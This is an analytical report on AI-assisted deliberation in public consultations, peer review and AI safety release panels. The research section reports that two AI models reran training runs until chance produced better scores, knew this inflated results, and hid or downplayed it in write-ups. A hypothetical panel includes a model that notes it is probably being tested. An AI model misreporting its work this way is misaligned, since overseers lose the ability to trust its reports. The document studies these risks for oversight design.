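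Governance bodies also differ. A public panel gathers ordinary people's views, and someone else decides what to do with them. An expert board meets repeatedly and advises or rules on specialist questions. A company safety committee decides, often from confidential evidence, whether a model is safe enough to release. The documented uses of machine assistance all involve the public. Safety committees may well use chatbots in their meetings, but no company seems to have published an evaluation of this.

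### A constitution written from public votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

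Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants don't reply to one another, so Polis avoids production blocking but also leaves out discussion. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

The software then sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group *g* that agreed with it:

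score(*s*) = Π<sub>g</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*).

Suppose the larger group contains 70% of voters, and 95% of it supports a statement that only half of the smaller group supports. Overall support is 81.5%, but multiplying the groups' support rates gives a score of only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The rule protects a minority, but the result also depends on how many groups the software finds. With two groups, a statement with 90% support in each would score 0.81 and pass. With four groups, it would score 0.66 and fail.

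People made most of the other choices. The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction to a model. They also left out demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one of which was based on principles from the public. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, and the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. A company can evidently train a working model on public principles. The experiment cannot show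 that Polis produced better principles than an ordinary survey would have, because no participants took an ordinary survey. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### Public forums on AI products

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has consulted the public through forums run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. A forum in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another followed a year later.

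According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India met in November 2025 on an AI-assisted platform to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Another Stanford team had built the platform, and Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part alongside Meta. The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were less wary if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing an action. Stanford planned a further forum with more companies for 2026.

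Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists these findings but names no product change that followed. The forum produced informed opinions, so there is no decision to score for quality.

Stanford used a stronger design in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares the participants with control groups, which can show whether taking part changed their opinions. To isolate the effect of automated moderation, Stanford would have to give some discussion groups a human moderator or no moderator.

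OpenAI has collected public input without having participants discuss the issues. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI risks on a survey website, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger role for software. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

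The 80% figure measures agreement between the public and a model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this reading depends on the model used and was probably influenced by the model's earlier training on human preferences. If the model favoured popular answers regardless of the Model Spec's content, the figure would overstate how closely the document matches public opinion.

OpenAI also tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model found patterns and tested its own proposals. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and wrote the proposals, which a model then checked. The researcher noticed a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated version missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not show the final proposals to the participants, and it concedes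 that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy.

### Sorting consultation responses

Governments have a different problem, which is too much text to read. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The software proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, a language model assigns themes to each response, and officials can check the assignments.

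Evaluators measure how well the tool matches human reviewers with the F1 score. For one response,

F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *a* + *b*),

where *m* is the number of themes that both assigned, *a* the number that only the tool assigned and *b* the number that only the reviewer assigned. If the tool chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The table gives averages for two consultations, one by the Scottish government on cosmetic procedures and one by a commission on the water industry.

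| | Tool against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |

For the Scottish consultation, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025, *Consult Evaluation*) asked officials to correct the tool's answers rather than sort the responses from scratch. The officials spent a median of 23 seconds on each response and changed nothing in 60% of them. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to accept it, so the score of 0.76 may overstate the tool's performance.

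The water figures come from the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check them. According to the release, Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, which had two chances to match. If agreement means assigning the same themes, a third human group as consistent as the other two would match at least one of them between 55% and 78% of the time. Consult's 83% is still above that range, but by far less than the gap between 83% and 55% suggests.

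In the Scottish evaluation, officials labelled 793 responses "Other", meaning that they contained a point missing from the list of themes, while Consult used that label 47 times. Some of the officials' labels were mistakes or marked general hostility, but others recorded new points. Consult was worst at finding these new points, and a regulator consulting on AI would most want to hear about a risk that nobody had listed.

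The UK government promised that a human would read every response to its consultation on copyright and AI, without using AI. According to the technology department's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (DSIT, 2025), about 80 officials read some 11,500 responses. Of those who replied through the online survey, 88% wanted AI developers to need a licence in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option, which it later dropped. Sorting errors could hardly have changed the ranking with a margin that wide, so the main benefit of human reading was probably trust. Many respondents were artists and writers whose work AI companies wanted to use, and they had reason to be suspicious of an AI summary of their objections.

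### AI feedback on peer reviews

Alignment researchers submit much of their work to machine-learning conferences, where small groups of reviewers judge papers with no correct answer to check against. Several reviewers score a paper, read the replies and may revise their scores. In a 2014 test at one conference, two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

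In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference with about 11,600 submissions. They assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted private comments asking the reviewer to make vague criticisms specific, pointing to passages that might answer a question, or flagging rude remarks. The system was not given the scores and did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

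Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. But all of those cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they show the system at its best. Among everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew on average by about 14 words more than in the control group.

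Papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the rest. If the three sets of papers were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the feedback did not shift the acceptance rate much or change many decisions. It is unknown whether the feedback made correct decisions more common, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

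The system also rarely made the most useful intervention for a research group, telling experts they have misunderstood something, because the researchers allowed this only when the system was certain and could quote the paper. Some of the control group probably used chatbots anyway. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis that found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews, and warns that models that draft whole reviews tend to inflate ratings.

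### People combined with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled a broader set of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

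In one study discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across the 2024 data, combinations did better than either alone when people were the stronger party (effect size 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Compared with the stronger party, combinations did worse on decisions (−0.27), and their results on creating content (0.19) were significantly better than on decisions.

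The same researchers have since automated their review. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the coding may be wrong, but the close match with the 2024 result makes a large error unlikely.

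These experiments mostly tested advisers. In the 2024 set, more than 95% of the systems gave a person input and left the final choice to that person, whereas a facilitator is supposed to stay neutral on the choice. The results still matter for evaluating a facilitator, because a group using one could do better than unaided groups but worse than the model alone. For a safety committee, the comparison with the model alone is informative but not decisive. Vaccaro and colleagues note that beating people alone is the relevant standard where safety or law rules out leaving the decision to a machine, or where the AI may not share human values. Both conditions clearly apply to a committee judging an AI model.

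### Research that a model has written up

Alignment teams increasingly discuss experiments that a model ran and described. Epoch AI, a research group, tested how far such descriptions can be trusted. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

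Both models overstated their findings. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Both companies have since released stronger models, which did better on the task, though the human method was probably in their training data.

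In a meeting, the inflated score in a write-up like this would be information that every member shared, while only those who had opened the logs, perhaps nobody, would know about the reruns. A facilitator that works from the group's discussion would summarise the score accurately but miss the reruns. A team would gain more from requiring someone to check the logs before the meeting than from any amount of prompting during it.

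### How these groups differ from trial groups

Results from trials of LLM facilitators may not carry over to boards, safety committees and research teams, which differ from the trial groups in several ways.

| | Groups in the trials | Boards, safety committees and research teams |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Often known to the researchers | Usually unknown when the group decides |
| Membership | Strangers who met once | Colleagues who meet repeatedly |
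| Rank | None | Managers, junior staff, outside advisers |
| Confidentiality | Anyone could share any fact | Some members may not see some facts |
| Expertise | Everyone could understand every fact | Only a specialist can assess some facts |
| Motives | Flat pay, or a reward for agreeing | Careers, budgets or products may depend on the result |

A facilitator can draw out facts whether or not a question has a right answer, so the increase in shared facts that Alsobay and colleagues found could well carry over to a committee without an answer key. The gain in correct choices is less likely to carry over, because participants in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* knew that the answer depended on counting exceptional ratings. Greater agreement probably would carry over, but the committee could not tell whether it had agreed on a good option.

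Research teams are better placed here because their experiments eventually produce results. Members could write down their predictions before a run, and the team could then compare how accurate the predictions were with and without a facilitator.

In a standing group, early disappointment or enthusiasm about a tool may fade, since Fuller and Dennis's teams overcame a poor tool within two days. The field studies also suggested that groups keep using a procedure if it suits a recurring task. Release reviews recur with each new model, so they are good candidates for a script. Findings on idea generation should also apply to standing groups, since Paulus's employees, who worked together daily, lost about as much by brainstorming aloud as strangers do. A research team of five trying to explain a strange result should have each member list possible explanations alone before anyone opens a shared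 chatbot.

The pooled finding that anonymity does not improve decisions comes mostly from studies of strangers who had little to fear, so hiding names might help more on a committee that includes someone senior, such as the head of the product. Names would also be harder to hide there. If only one member works on security, it will be obvious who wrote an unsigned comment about missing security logs, even after a language model has reworded it.

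**Confidentiality.** The shared facilitator in the hiring trial worked from a list of who held which facts, but on a safety committee that list may itself be secret. A question such as "Does the security team have anything to add about March?" would reveal to everyone that something had happened in March. An alignment team may also not want the model it is studying to learn how the team tests it, and a stored transcript could end up in later training data.

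In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, though the researchers regard that comparison as exploratory. The city and hiring trials recruited online, so they might understate what professionals would gain. But a facilitator could simply count the facts in those trials, whereas on a safety committee one fact may outweigh ten others, and specialists have to judge which one. Groups have repeatedly failed to act on decisive facts they had heard, which seems more likely when most members cannot judge a fact's importance.

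Members of the trial groups had no reason to mislead each other, so the finding that prompts bring out more facts is least likely to hold when a member wants to withhold a fact. If asked whether everything relevant has come up, that member may falsely say yes, and the summary will then include that answer.

### A hypothetical release panel

Suppose a company asks four people whether its safety tests support releasing a new model. All four have a summary showing that the model passed all four tests, and each also knows of a weakness in one of the tests.

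| Test | Result in the summary | Weakness | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Below the company's limit | Staff tested a version from before the last round of training | Head of testing |
| Harmful requests | The model refused 98% | In many transcripts the model wrote that it was probably being tested | Alignment researcher |
| Six-week pilot | No serious incidents | Monitoring was switched off for four of the six weeks | Security engineer |
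| Attacks by outside experts | None succeeded | The experts could not use the web browser that the released model will have | Product manager |

Each member sees three sound tests and one doubtful one, and leans towards release. Their combined information shows that none of the four tests supports release. This is a hidden profile in which everyone starts by favouring the same wrong option, as in the city trial, where the facilitator did not improve choices.

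Suppose the panel would postpone the release if it heard at least three of the weaknesses, and that members mention their own independently of one another. The chances of postponement are then as follows.

| Chance that a member mentions the weakness | Average number mentioned | At least three mentioned | All four mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 48% | 13% |
| 0.6, but the product manager stays silent | 1.8 | 22% | 0% |
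| 0.9 | 3.6 | 95% | 66% |

A facilitator that doubled each member's chance of speaking up, from 0.3 to 0.6, would be a great success by the standards of the trials, but the panel would still catch the problem only 48% of the time. If one member stayed silent, that would fall to 22%. Raising each member's chance of speaking up to 0.9 probably requires a duty to disclose. For example, each member could complete a form before the meeting, stating for every test which version staff tested, what tools it had, how they monitored it and what could make the result misleading.

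The form does not require a language model, but a model could help by comparing the documents, for instance by flagging that the version number in the test log differs from the one in the release plan. That would expose the first weakness even if the head of testing said nothing.

Hearing the facts might still not be enough. After two weaknesses came up, a running summary would show two sound tests and two doubtful ones, which could look like reason enough to go ahead. The facilitator should instead ask what each remaining test would show if it had a similar flaw, and argue against treating release as the default. A devil's advocate is more useful here than in the hiring trial, where it often had to argue against the right answer.

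Real panels also face questions that no member can settle with the available evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not regard its own measurements of the model's capabilities as robust (METR, 2026). It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An LLM facilitator could make sure that a panel discussed how much such a judgement depends on the developer's own figures, but it could not supply better figures.

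A company could test these inferences cheaply with staged reviews. It would give its own staff a case file for an invented model, plant flaws like the four in the table, and randomly assign panels to a facilitator, the written form, both or neither. Because the organisers would know the flaws, unlike in a real review, they could count how many each panel recorded and check whether it postponed the release. The panels would also have the rank, expertise and working relationships that online trials lack. Staff would have less motive to withhold information than in a real review, however, since no product would actually be delayed.

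### A facilitator built by the company under review

Confidentiality gives a company a reason to use its own model to facilitate its safety committee, because the discussion then stays inside the company. An outside board might use the same model because the company supplies it free. In both cases, the company whose release is under review built the model that summarises the arguments against that release.

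A facilitator could be biased without the company intending it. Parisi and colleagues found that ordinary facilitators moved money away from one charity, apparently without being designed to. A facilitator trained to be agreeable might describe a test failure as a "remaining question", or end a discussion once most members seemed content. It might also share blind spots with the model under review if both came from the same training process.

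A committee could not detect from its own record that a facilitator had made votes for release more likely. If a facilitator raised the chance of such a vote from 70% to 80%, a trial would need about 290 panels with the facilitator and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A committee that reviewed twenty releases a year would need almost thirty years to hold 580 meetings.

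Replaying cases is more practical. The organisers could feed the same recorded discussion many times to facilitators built on models from several developers. Reviewers who do not know which model wrote each summary could then mark the facts it omits or softens. If the company's own model left out unfavourable facts more often than the others did, the committee should not use it. Agreement between the models would be less reassuring, because models from different families may make similar errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge about their own automated checks.

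For the 2025 forum on AI agents, academics and civil-society groups vetted the briefing material for balance, so the companies did not control what participants read. A board could likewise have an outside body choose the facilitator, write its instructions and keep a full log of its messages, including private messages to members. The board could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which protects confidential material without relying on the company under review.

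The simplest protection is to limit what the facilitator does. A program that only asks fixed questions and displays members' own words has little room to steer the discussion. The group would lose the summaries that seemed to help in the hiring trial, but members could write those themselves, with the person most doubtful about release drafting the list of reasons to wait.
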